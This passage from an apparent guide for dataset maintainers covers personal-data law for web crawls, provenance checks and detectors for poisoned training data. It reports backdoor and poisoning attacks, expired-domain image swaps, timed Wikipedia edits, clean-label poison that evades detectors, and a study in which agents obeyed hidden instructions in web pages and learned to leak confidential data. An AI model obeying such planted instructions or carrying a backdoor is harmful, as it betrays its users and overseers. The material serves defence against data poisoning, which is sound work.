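| Company's main phone number | No | No | No objection, since companies publish it to receive calls |
| Public official's named work email | Yes | Yes | Usually fine for public business, but not for harassment |
| Author's name on an article | Yes | Yes | Fine, and removing it may deny the author credit |
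| Leaked home address | Yes | Yes | A clear violation |
| Dead person's medical record | Unclear | No | Depends, since confidentiality can outlast death |

Whether a record is personal data can depend on small details. A company phone number that reaches one employee is personal data, while an email address such as "info@" usually is not. The GDPR leaves data about dead people to national laws, such as Denmark's, which protects it for ten years after death. US health privacy rules protect a person's health records for 50 years after death. If a dead parent's record reveals an inherited disease in a living child, it is also personal data about the child.

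Both legal definitions treat an author's name and a leaked address the same way, although most people would want a maintainer to keep the name and remove the address. Contextual integrity distinguishes them, but it relies on facts that may not be in the record. A detector can recognise a street address, for example, but without the source it cannot determine whether the address came from a stolen customer file or a shop's contact page. Contextual integrity also may not give a clear answer where people have no settled expectations, as was the case with model training until recently.

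The choice of definition also changes a detector's score. Suppose a detector flags 100 pages that each name a living person, and 60 of those people are bylined writers or officials acting in public. Its precision is 100% if the target is personal data under the GDPR, but 40% if the target is information whose release would violate somebody's expectations. Nearly every news article qualifies under the GDPR definition, so a maintainer cannot just delete everything that does.

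### What EU authorities require of those who train on scraped data

The GDPR allows training on personal data only with a legal basis. Developers who scrape the web can hardly ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on *legitimate interest*. In December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explained how national authorities should assess that claim. The duties fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A maintainer who scrapes and releases pages will often be a controller, separate from the developers who later train on those pages.

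The controller has to pass three tests and document the reasoning. For example, a maintainer might want to release posts from a cooking forum so that researchers can build a recipe assistant.

1. *The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real.* Building a conversational assistant can qualify. Collecting posts in case they prove useful probably would not.
2. *The processing must be necessary.* If the maintainer could achieve the same purpose without personal data, using it is not necessary. The assistant needs the recipes but hardly the members' email addresses.
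3. *The members' interests must not outweigh the maintainer's.* This depends on how sensitive the posts are, how many people they affect, whether any are children, and whether members could reasonably expect this use. They wrote for other cooks.

If the balancing test goes against the maintainer, safeguards can change the result. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, which it considers particularly suitable for training language models, where the real ones often do not matter. It also suggests excluding especially intrusive websites, not scraping sites that refuse crawlers, waiting between collection and use so that people can object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. Safeguards that the law already requires do not count in the maintainer's favor. People keep their right to object in any case, and developers who scrape data can rarely claim the exemption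 from informing them.

Sensitive attributes are harder to deal with because EU law forbids processing them unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The EU's Court of Justice asks whether they intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data public, so a post that strangers can read may not qualify. The court has also held that when someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that moment, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Read literally, the ruling could extend the ban to an entire forum dataset because of one member's post about their diabetes. The EDPB quotes this ruling without working out what it means for web crawls. It does suggest, however, that screening during collection may carry more legal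 weight than screening afterwards.

Unlawful training can affect companies that deploy someone else's model, so they should check whether the developer broke the law in training it, and check more thoroughly where the risks are higher. If the finished model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not affect its later use, but the EDPB does not accept that every model is anonymous, because some can repeat personal information from their training data. When a developer claims that a model is anonymous, regulators should look for documentation of each data source, including measures that an outside dataset provider took. The dataset maintainer's screening records would help the developer supply this documentation.

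### Whether the EU has changed its definition

As of December 2026, the GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed, but the European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In September 2025, the Court of Justice had ruled that *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names and somebody holds the key, are not personal data for every recipient in every case. The Commission wanted to write a version of this ruling into the definition. Under the proposal, as White (2026) describes it in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily be personal even if they could be used to identify someone. In the cooking forum example, if the maintainer replaced usernames with codes and kept the key, a developer who downloaded the posts might argue that the GDPR did not apply to them, even though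 a determined reader could recognise some members from their stories.

The EU's data protection authorities and member states opposed the change. The member states' negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the current definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. It would also state explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that many already do so, but on legally disputed ground. People would keep a right to object, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). In *AI*, the campaign group noyb (2026) complains of "massive loopholes for AI" and writes that member states "passed" a change to the GDPR, which is an overstatement. The European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027, and negotiations come after that. The part of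 the package that became law in July 2026 postponed deadlines in the AI Act and did not change the definition of personal data.

### Whether public availability settles the matter

Nearly everything in a web crawl was public when the crawler found it. Some people think this settles the matter, and their best argument is that another copy of a public page reveals nothing new. Search engines, historians and journalists reuse public pages without asking everyone on them, and a rule against it would stop much valuable work. Deleting a record from a dataset also leaves the original online. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a large collection of image links, one of its creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible, since the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites this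 exchange as an example of what is wrong with current practice. But the paper also supports another argument for openness. Its audit found passport numbers in CommonPool, a similar dataset, and was possible because CommonPool was public. Strict limits on public datasets could push scraping into companies whose data outsiders cannot inspect.

However, a record can be public even if the person it describes never chose to publish it. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person whom data are about from the person who uploads them, and the patient in LAION-5B may have had no say in the upload. Gathering scattered facts can also do harm that the separate facts do not. The US Supreme Court recognised this in 1989 when it refused to release a man's compiled criminal record, although much of the information was already in public files around the country.

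Copies can also remain in a dataset after people decide they don't want them used. CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, but many sites began to refuse AI crawlers only in 2023. When Hong and colleagues examined its download tool, it honoured refusals attached to single images but ignored those covering a whole site. Tools that let people remove themselves help only those who already suspect they are in the dataset.

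The EDPB seems right to treat public availability as one factor in what people can reasonably expect, alongside the source, its privacy settings and whether they know the information is online. The argument that a copy reveals nothing new is convincing for an author's name or an official's email, which their owners meant to be public. It is weak for a leaked address, and it fails when the original page is gone, because the dataset may then be the only remaining source of the information. Maintainers can find some of these missing pages by trying to fetch them again before releasing the dataset.

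## Checking where records came from and whether they changed

When a maintainer fetches a page again, perhaps to see whether a leaked address is still online, they can also compare the new copy with the earlier one to see whether the page has changed. This comparison is part of checking a record's *provenance*, meaning where it came from, who made it and what has happened to it since.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that several well-known datasets lacked checks on where records came from and whether they had changed. They described one weakness in datasets made of links and another in periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit.

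### Links whose content changes

The pictures behind a list of links can change after the maintainer has made the list. Carlini and colleagues call it *split-view poisoning* when someone changes them deliberately. The easiest way to do this is through an expired web domain. Website owners rent their domain names, and once they stop paying, anyone can take over the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The captions don't change, because they are in the list.

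In 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten image datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. These are five of the ten:

| Dataset | Year released | Images on expired domains | Images an outsider could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
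| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. An attack needs far fewer. In a private copy of the dataset, they replaced 1,000 pictures without changing the captions, then trained a model on the result. The model mislabeled a picture of their choosing 60% of the time. Text models may be about as sensitive, since Hu and colleagues produced a weak backdoor with 2,500 documents, only 0.0005% of the training data.

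The team also registered some of the expired domains and logged requests for images without serving any. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had done so.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, often within minutes. But a bad edit can stay in a dataset for years if a snapshot is taken before they undo it. Carlini and colleagues use the term *frontrunning* for an edit timed to exploit this.

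Timing edits to reach a snapshot before they were reversed was feasible because the snapshots began on known dates and went through the articles in a fixed order. From past snapshots, the team could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. Without making any edits, they combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how long reversals took. About a third of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. The team estimated that timed edits could have reached the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many of those languages have little other text for a model to learn from.

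The 6.5% figure measures how much of Wikipedia was exposed. An attacker couldn't have changed that many articles at once, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks vandals. But an attack that needs only 250 documents would require changing a far smaller share.

### How a hash check works

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, always gives the same code for the same file and a completely different one if even a single bit changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The check has four steps:

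1. When first collecting a picture, the maintainer computes its hash.
2. The maintainer publishes the hash next to the link and caption.
3. The user's download program computes the hash of whatever the link now returns.
4. If the two codes differ, the program discards the picture.

Checking hashes of the pictures stops split-view poisoning completely if everyone does each step properly, but in practice people have made mistakes at several steps. One LAION release included hashes of the link and caption, which can't show whether the picture has changed. PubFig and FaceScrub, two datasets of faces, had proper hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. If a maintainer computes the hashes a year after collecting the links, an attacker may already have replaced some of the pictures, and the replacements will then pass the check.

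After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

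### What hash checks throw away

A hash check flags every change, and most changes are harmless. A website may shrink its pictures to load faster, save them in a newer format or upload sharper versions. A hash check can't distinguish these changes from a poisoned replacement.

Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. By 2023, this was left of its 3.3 million pictures:

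| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |
| Online and identical | 1.1 million |

If nearly all the changed pictures are harmless, the false positive rate is 1.8 million out of 2.9 million, or 62%. That is about a hundred times the rate of Telltale, the detector in the earlier example. If someone had poisoned 290 of the pictures still online, the check would have flagged them all, along with about 6,200 harmless pictures for each poisoned one. A user who keeps only pictures with matching hashes is left with a third of the dataset. That third is probably not a random sample, because a site that converts its pictures tends to convert all of them.

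The loss should be smaller for people who download soon after release. Maintainers can avoid it entirely by distributing the pictures instead of links, but storage costs, copyright and privacy often prevent this.

Checking whether a domain has also changed hands can keep many harmless pictures from being discarded. To find past attacks on CC3M, the team looked at domains with more than ten pictures and searched for those that had changed their pictures and appeared to have changed hands. With exact hashes, only three domains met both conditions, few enough to check by hand. One belonged to a speculator who served advertisements in place of every image. The other two still had their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their pictures. This method would miss an original owner who substitutes poisoned pictures, but it works well against the cheap attack that prompted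 the research.

### Perceptual hashes

A *perceptual hash* is a code computed from how a picture looks instead of from its exact bytes. A typical method shrinks the picture, removes the colour and records the broad pattern of light and dark. Similar pictures get similar codes, and the maintainer chooses how much two codes can differ and still count as a match.

| What happened to the picture | Cryptographic hash | Perceptual hash |
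|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Resized or re-encoded | Fails | Usually passes |
| Replaced by an advertisement | Fails | Fails |
| Replaced by poison made to resemble the original | Fails | May pass |

COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which are useful against accidental changes but not against a determined attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and they conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

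How much change a check tolerates also depends on its threshold. Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so the team compared pictures using CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers representing its content. They counted a picture as modified if its similarity to the original fell below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Five months after the dataset's release, this flagged 175 million pictures, about 43% of the dataset. Four months later, the count had risen by only 8 million. It should have risen much more if websites were steadily changing their pictures, so part of the first count probably reflects differences in how the team and the dataset's makers processed the images.

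Perceptual hashes are still useful for sorting. A maintainer could accept pictures that pass the exact check, discard those that fail both checks, and send those that pass only the perceptual check to a detector that examines their content. For CC3M, that would leave at most 1.8 million pictures to examine instead of 2.9 million.

### Random order and waiting periods

Hashes cannot prevent frontrunning, because the bad edit is already in the official copy when the maintainer computes them. The defence is to make an attacker keep the edit live for longer.

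One way is to copy the articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to catch vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If copying takes 24 hours and an article's turn could come at any point, the chance that it falls while a bad edit is live is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10.4%

so about 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot. The remaining 10% looks worse than the 6.5% estimated for the predictable schedule, but the two figures are not comparable. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate that counts an edit only if it would have succeeded under the least favourable timing. The calculation for random order also assumes that attackers do not simply repeat an edit after someone reverts it.

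The other way is for Wikipedia to copy an article, hold the copy for a day, apply any reversals that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then publish it. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators' changes should count, since otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. The method works less well for articles with little activity and for small language editions, where a bad edit may last for weeks.

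The team told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the weakness, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA's joint guidance with the Australian Cyber Security Centre discussed earlier, still described the snapshots as happening at known times. Maintainers of datasets built from Wikipedia can act without waiting for a change. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so they can take a snapshot, check the next week's edits and drop any text that an editor removed.

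### Signatures, ledgers and contributor histories

The NSA wrote the joint guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and several foreign agencies. The guidance recommends *digital signatures* as well as hashes. A contributor signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. The agencies want the original data signed, and every later revision signed by whoever made it.

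They also want a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If a maintainer crops a picture, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. This keeps the maintainer's own processing from looking like tampering, although outside websites will still change their pictures without notice. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops and audits the data. A permanent ledger can conflict with privacy, so it should contain hashes, dates and sources instead of the records themselves. Otherwise it will preserve personal information that a maintainer has tried to remove.

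A signature proves that somebody used a key, but not who used it. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with supply-chain signatures attached. Although this attack involved software, a stolen key would work the same way on a signed dataset.

Contributor histories have a similar weakness, because an attacker can take over an account with a good record. A maintainer who checks an account's age, its past contributions and how often others reversed its work could still miss the takeover. StepSecurity describes how someone used an existing contributor's account to put a malicious change into a Microsoft code repository, hours before GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

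Even with a reliable history of who contributed each record, screening can still flag far more harmless records than poisoned ones. Suppose that new accounts supply a tenth of a dataset's records and all of its poison. Screening only their records raises the prevalence of poison among the screened records tenfold, for example from one in a million to one in 100,000. At Telltale's error rates, precision would rise from about 0.016% to 0.16%, so the detector would still flag more than 600 harmless records for each poisoned one. A maintainer who instead refused all records from new accounts would lose the contributions of harmless newcomers, who are the majority.

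### Text written by models

Text that a model has rewritten no longer matches any web page, so a useful record of its origin would include the model and its version, the prompt, the source text and the date. The model's name matters partly because one model can pass a hidden trait to another through harmless-looking text.

The origin is harder to record when a model gathers the material by itself. Developers often train AI agents (models that use websites and software tools) on recordings of a stronger agent doing the same tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the web pages or tools the stronger agent uses contain hidden instructions. The stronger agent follows them, the recording includes the harmful action, and the weaker agent learns to repeat it when a trigger appears. They poisoned 200 of 4,000 recordings this way in one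 test and 1,242 of 54,000 in another. A small number of poisoned recordings was enough to make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. The defences they tried, including screening the data, either failed to reduce the attack's success or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

A provenance record would correctly show that a trusted model made these recordings on the developer's own system. To be useful here, it also has to list every page and tool output the model saw. Once somebody found a bad page, the maintainer could then remove all the recordings that involved it.

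Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, that poisoned datasets and saved models can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. The account concerns post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent. Datasets for those stages are usually small enough to distribute in full, with a hash and a signature for every record, so maintainers have less excuse for skipping hash and signature checks than they would with a web crawl.

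### Records that were poisoned from the start

A picture that an artist alters with Nightshade before posting it can pass every check described so far. The maintainer computes the hash from the altered picture, so it will match for as long as the file stays online. The artist could also sign the picture with a genuine key and have a spotless history. Provenance checks can show that a record is the one the maintainer collected, and perhaps who made it, but not whether it was harmless to begin with.

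Web crawls often have no earlier trusted version to compare with. Ordinary pages can change completely from one month to the next, and nobody reviews the changes. The NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one, but this check would also remove most of the rare material that makes a crawl valuable. It also offers little protection against someone who posts the same claim under thousands of articles. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check a web crawl properly not to use one until there are better ways to establish trust.

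Provenance is more useful once another method has found a poisoned record. A maintainer who kept each record's address, author and date can then look up everything else from the same source, including records that no detector flagged. Without that information, they can remove only the record already found.

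## Finding poison by how a model responds to it

A poisoned picture can come from a trusted source, match its hash and look normal, but still affect a model in an unusual way. A maintainer can look for that effect by training a *proxy model*, which is used only to inspect the dataset. The maintainer measures how the proxy responds to each record, removes the suspicious records, discards the proxy and releases the remaining records. This can all happen before anyone trains a model for use.

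Examining the pictures directly works much less well than examining how a model responds to them. When Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried their detector on raw pixels in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ordinary differences between pictures hid the poison. Training helps because a trigger strongly predicts the label the attacker chose, so the model learns to amplify the trigger's signal.

The proxy can differ from the model that users will later train, but detection works only if the proxy learns the backdoor. In the same experiments, 250 poisoned images usually planted a backdoor in one type of image network but often failed to do so in another. A maintainer who chose the second type as a proxy could approve a dataset that would still plant a backdoor in someone else's model.

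Most of the computing time goes to training the proxy. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, needed 1,365 seconds to train one on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and another 180 seconds to find the poison. They count only the 180 seconds as extra, since developers have to train a model anyway. A maintainer who only publishes data has to run both steps just to find the poison, and a web crawl is thousands of times larger than CIFAR-10.

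### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues is the simplest of this family, and many later detectors build on it.

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the records with one label. For each, save its *representation*, the list of numbers that one of the model's later layers computes from it.
3. Subtract the average representation from each one.
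4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each record by how far it lies from the average along that direction, squared.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned records the maintainer thinks the class could contain.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain on what is left.

If r is a record's representation, m the average and v the direction (with length 1), then

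score = ((r − m) · v)²

Real representations have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a class has six clean records and two poisoned ones, and their average is (3, 3):

| Record | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 2) | (−3, −1) | 8 |
| Clean | (2, 0) | (−1, −3) | 8 |
| Clean | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
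| Clean | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Poisoned | (7, 8) | (4, 5) | 40.5 |
| Poisoned | (8, 7) | (5, 4) | 40.5 |

These points vary most along the diagonal, along which both numbers rise together. A centred record (a, b) lies (a + b)/√2 along it, so its score is (a + b)²/2. The poisoned records score about five times as high as any clean one. A maintainer who expected at most two poisoned records would remove three records: both poisoned ones and one of the clean ones that scored 8.

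The poison stands out here because it makes up a quarter of the class and lies far from the rest. In general, if a share s of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance d apart, the gap adds s(1 − s)d² to the variance along the line between them. When s is small, this can be less than the natural variation in some other direction, and the method then measures that variation instead. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

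d² ≥ 6σ²/s

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. "Works" means that some threshold exists which fewer than a share s of the clean records exceed and fewer than a share s of the poisoned ones fall below. At 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and at 0.1% about 77σ. The method can succeed at shorter distances, since nobody tuned the constant 6, but the trend is unfavourable. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the distance the proof needs grows tenfold.

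Tran and colleagues tested the method by adding 250 or 500 mislabeled pictures with a small mark to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 pictures. One round of removal left between 0 and 57 of the 250, and between 0 and 7 of the 500. In the worst case, with 57 left, the trigger worked on the retrained model only 2% of the time, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poison. This fits the finding that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned records.

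The paper gives no false positive rate, but the method's design largely determines it. With a limit of 250, the method removes 375 pictures from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, a false positive rate of about 7%. The maintainer also has to guess the limit, because it can't be determined from the data.

### Clusters and robust covariance

*Activation clustering* also examines one class at a time. It splits the representations from the last hidden layer into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, the maintainer treats the smaller one as poison. The maintainer doesn't need to guess how much of the data is poisoned, but a class without poison may also split clearly, such as a "bird" class that contains both ostriches and sparrows.

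SPECTRE, published in 2021, addresses a weakness in spectral signatures. Clean pictures vary more in some directions than in others, which can hide poison that shifts a class in a direction where clean pictures vary little. SPECTRE therefore rescales the representations so that clean data vary about equally in every direction. This step, called *whitening*, makes the poisoned records stand out more. It requires the covariance of the clean records, a table of how much each pair of numbers varies together. Poisoned records would distort an ordinary estimate of the covariance, so SPECTRE uses a *robust* estimate, which a small number of extreme records cannot shift far. The maintainer still has to estimate what share of the records is poisoned.

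These methods have done badly on some data other than photographs. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues tested all three on network traffic records, some with clean-label poison. With 0.5% of the records poisoned, spectral signatures removed 1,000 records and caught about 5 of the 714 poisoned ones, roughly what random removal would have caught. SPECTRE did no better when removing few records and usually failed to finish when removing more. Activation clustering never identified the poison. The proxy was a small, simple network, and the researchers suspect that its representations differ in structure from those of image networks.

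Their own detector, which does not use representations, groups the harmless-labeled records by a few important features, assumes that the largest group is clean, and trains a model on it together with the records labeled malicious. It then adds the groups on which the model makes the smallest errors, retrains, and repeats until the training set includes 80% of the groups. With one type of model, this kept out at least 97% of the poison when the trigger was conspicuous. When the trigger imitated normal traffic, between 31% and 65% of the poison got through.

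How well spectral signatures work also depends on their settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 combinations of settings on computer code in nine attack scenarios. No combination was best in every scenario, and the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of them. In one scenario, the attack still worked every time after screening with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time after screening with better ones.

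Le and colleagues found that the detection rate was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked after filtering. This is probably because the amount of poison left matters more than the share removed. Every attack they tried succeeded with only 1% poison, so if 10% of the records were poisoned, a detector that removed 90% of those could still leave enough for the attack to work.

### Watching the loss

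Other detectors use the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is for a record. ASSET and confusion training both need a small set of records that the maintainer knows are clean.

*ASSET* (2023) trains a model towards two opposing goals, a low loss on a clean set and a high loss on the whole suspect dataset. For clean records, the two goals roughly cancel out. Poisoned records appear only in the suspect dataset, so their loss ends up high. *ASSET* tests this method against seven attacks on an image classifier, with poison shares from 0.05% to 10%.

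Confusion training gives the clean set random labels and trains a model on it together with the suspect data. The random labels prevent the model from learning what cats and airplanes look like, but it can still learn that a trigger means "cat" because no record in the clean set contains the trigger. A record is suspicious if the model still predicts its label.

Telltale, the detector that raised the false alarms in the earlier examples, needs no clean set. Gao and colleagues reason that a model trained on a poisoned dataset learns two tasks, the real one and the backdoor, and that the loss on each changes differently during training.

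1. Train the proxy in the normal way and save every record's loss after each pass through the data.
2. Discard the losses from before training settles down. In one test, this kept passes 93 to 120.
3. Compress each record's remaining losses into a shorter series with a small neural network.
4. Apply a *Fourier transform*, which describes the series as a sum of regular waves, each with a size and a timing.
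5. Group the records with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and does not need to know how many groups there are. It can put a clean dataset into a single group.

A simple rule that flags high or low losses would not be enough. Poisoned pictures had lower losses than clean ones when the attack used a plain white square and a wrong label, but higher losses under Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 25 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10. Each step of Telltale also matters. For example, without the Fourier transform, its detection rate in one test fell to 83.3% and its false positive rate rose to 40.1%.

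In two of the tests, about 60% of the poisoned pictures that Telltale missed had no effect, since the model did not give them the attacker's label. The model misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures that Telltale flagged, which fits the earlier warning that detectors tend to remove unusual records.

Telltale found 94.65% of the poison in recordings of spoken digits and flagged 0.75% of the clean images in a large set of photographs. Both results are slightly worse than the limits Gao and colleagues give for all their tests, which are at least 95.52% of poison found and at most 0.61% of clean records flagged.

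### Backdoors that are harder to learn

Hou and colleagues argue that most of these detectors depend on backdoors being easier to learn than real features. This is usually true when every poisoned record has the same label. It may not be true of an *all-to-all* attack, where the wrong label depends on the object in the picture, because the model has to recognise both the trigger and the object. In an *untargeted* attack, the wrong labels are random, so the model cannot learn any one answer.

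Confusion training was tested against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Eight of the attacks had a single target label, and it found over 98% of the poison in seven of them and none in the eighth, a clean-label attack. The other 14 attacks were all-to-all or untargeted. Confusion training never found more than 15.52% of the poison in these, and activation clustering never found more than 0.66%.

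The detector FLARE uses every hidden layer because the layer that best separates the poison varies from attack to attack. For each picture, it saves the most atypical value of every feature in each layer and combines these values into one list. It then divides the dataset into two clusters and flags the one that holds together over the wider range of densities. Pictures with the same trigger should form a tight cluster, while clean pictures split into classes such as cats and ships. Because this split can interfere with detection, FLARE drops the last layers, where classes are most distinct, until the clean pictures stay together.

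FLARE found at least 95% of the poison in 21 of the 22 attacks and 80.52% in the other. But it is sensitive to its settings. Raising one threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the false positive rate against a clean-label attack from zero to 33.89%.

### A test with a guarantee

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) wanted a test with a mathematical guarantee of detecting any attack that works, including one built to violate a detector's assumptions. Their *conformal separability test* compares a model trained on a trusted dataset with one trained on the suspect dataset.

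For each picture and possible label, each model computes a *p-value*, the share of reference records that fit their own labels no better than the picture fits that label. Labels with a p-value above a small cut-off, ε, form the picture's *prediction set*. If the records are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. The test flags a picture when the two models' prediction sets have no label in common.

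Suppose the picture is a stop sign with a sticker on it, and ε is 0.05:

| Label | p-value, trusted model | p-value, suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The trusted model's set contains only "stop" and the suspect model's only "speed limit", so the test flags the picture. Two models trained on independent clean datasets should rarely disagree like this. Both sets contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)², so the chance that they share no label is at most

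1 − (1 − ε)² = 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title implies. An attack counts as "effective" only if the trusted model's set of possible labels excludes the attacker's label and the suspect model's set excludes every other label. The two sets then cannot overlap, so detection follows almost directly from the definition. An attack that makes the attacker's label only the most likely of several may go undetected. The 9.75% figure limits false alarms, not missed attacks. It applies to independent datasets, but in the experiments the suspect dataset was an altered copy of the trusted one.

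The team also tested new pictures rather than the training records a maintainer would want to remove. To use the test for screening, a maintainer would need a trusted dataset of the same kind, such as an earlier release that people had checked, and a web crawl rarely has one.

### How the detectors compare

The tests differ too much for this table to serve as a ranking. The rates for SPECTRE and the false positive rate for spectral signatures are calculated from published counts.

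| Detector | What it looks for | Data and attack | Poison share | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | High scores along one direction | CIFAR-10, small mark, wrong label | 0.5% | 77–100% | about 7% |
| Activation clustering | Two groups within a class | CIFAR-10, patch, wrong label | 10% | 99.54% | 0.00% |
| SPECTRE | High scores after robust rescaling | Network traffic, clean label | 0.5% | about 0.3% | about 0.3% |
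| ASSET | High loss after training with opposing goals | CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 90.72% | 1.46% |
| Confusion training | Labels the model learns despite random ones | CIFAR-10, patch, wrong label | 10% | 100% | 6.74% |
| Confusion training | Same | CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 12.00% | 8.31% |
| Telltale | Unusual pattern of losses late in training | CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 95.52% | 0.61% |
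| FLARE | A tight cluster across all layers | CIFAR-10, 22 attacks | 10% | 80.52–100% | 0.00–0.27% |
| Conformal separability test | Disagreement with a trusted model | CIFAR-10, patch, new pictures | 1% | 98.6% | 1.6% |

A detector's result on one attack doesn't reliably predict its result on another. Confusion training scored 100% on one attack and 12% on another. ASSET did well against Narcissus, but against a backdoor that worked on just one kind of object, it found only 73.38% of the poison and flagged 37.52% of clean pictures. Maintainers don't know which attack they face, so they may learn more from a detector's worst result than from its best.

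### Attacks designed to blend in

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published attacks designed to break the assumption that poisoned and clean records form separate groups inside a model. They added pictures to the training data that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. A model trained on this data cannot rely on the trigger alone, so it represents poisoned pictures much like clean ones. According to Gao and colleagues, the attacks defeated spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE.

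Clean-label poison can blend in without that step. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, with the method set to flag about 135. Random flagging would have caught about 17 of the poisoned pictures. The method caught none for most pairs of classes, and nearly half for only one pair. Where it caught none, the poisoned pictures must have been closer to the average than many of the clean ones, so searching for outliers would work less well than flagging at random.

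Searching for outliers also works poorly when poisoned records sit close to each other. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues exploited this weakness in attacks on simple text classifiers, published in final form in 2022. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and evaded detectors based on neighbours, losses and directions of greatest variance. They were trying to reduce accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, so outlier detection can also miss poison that has no trigger.

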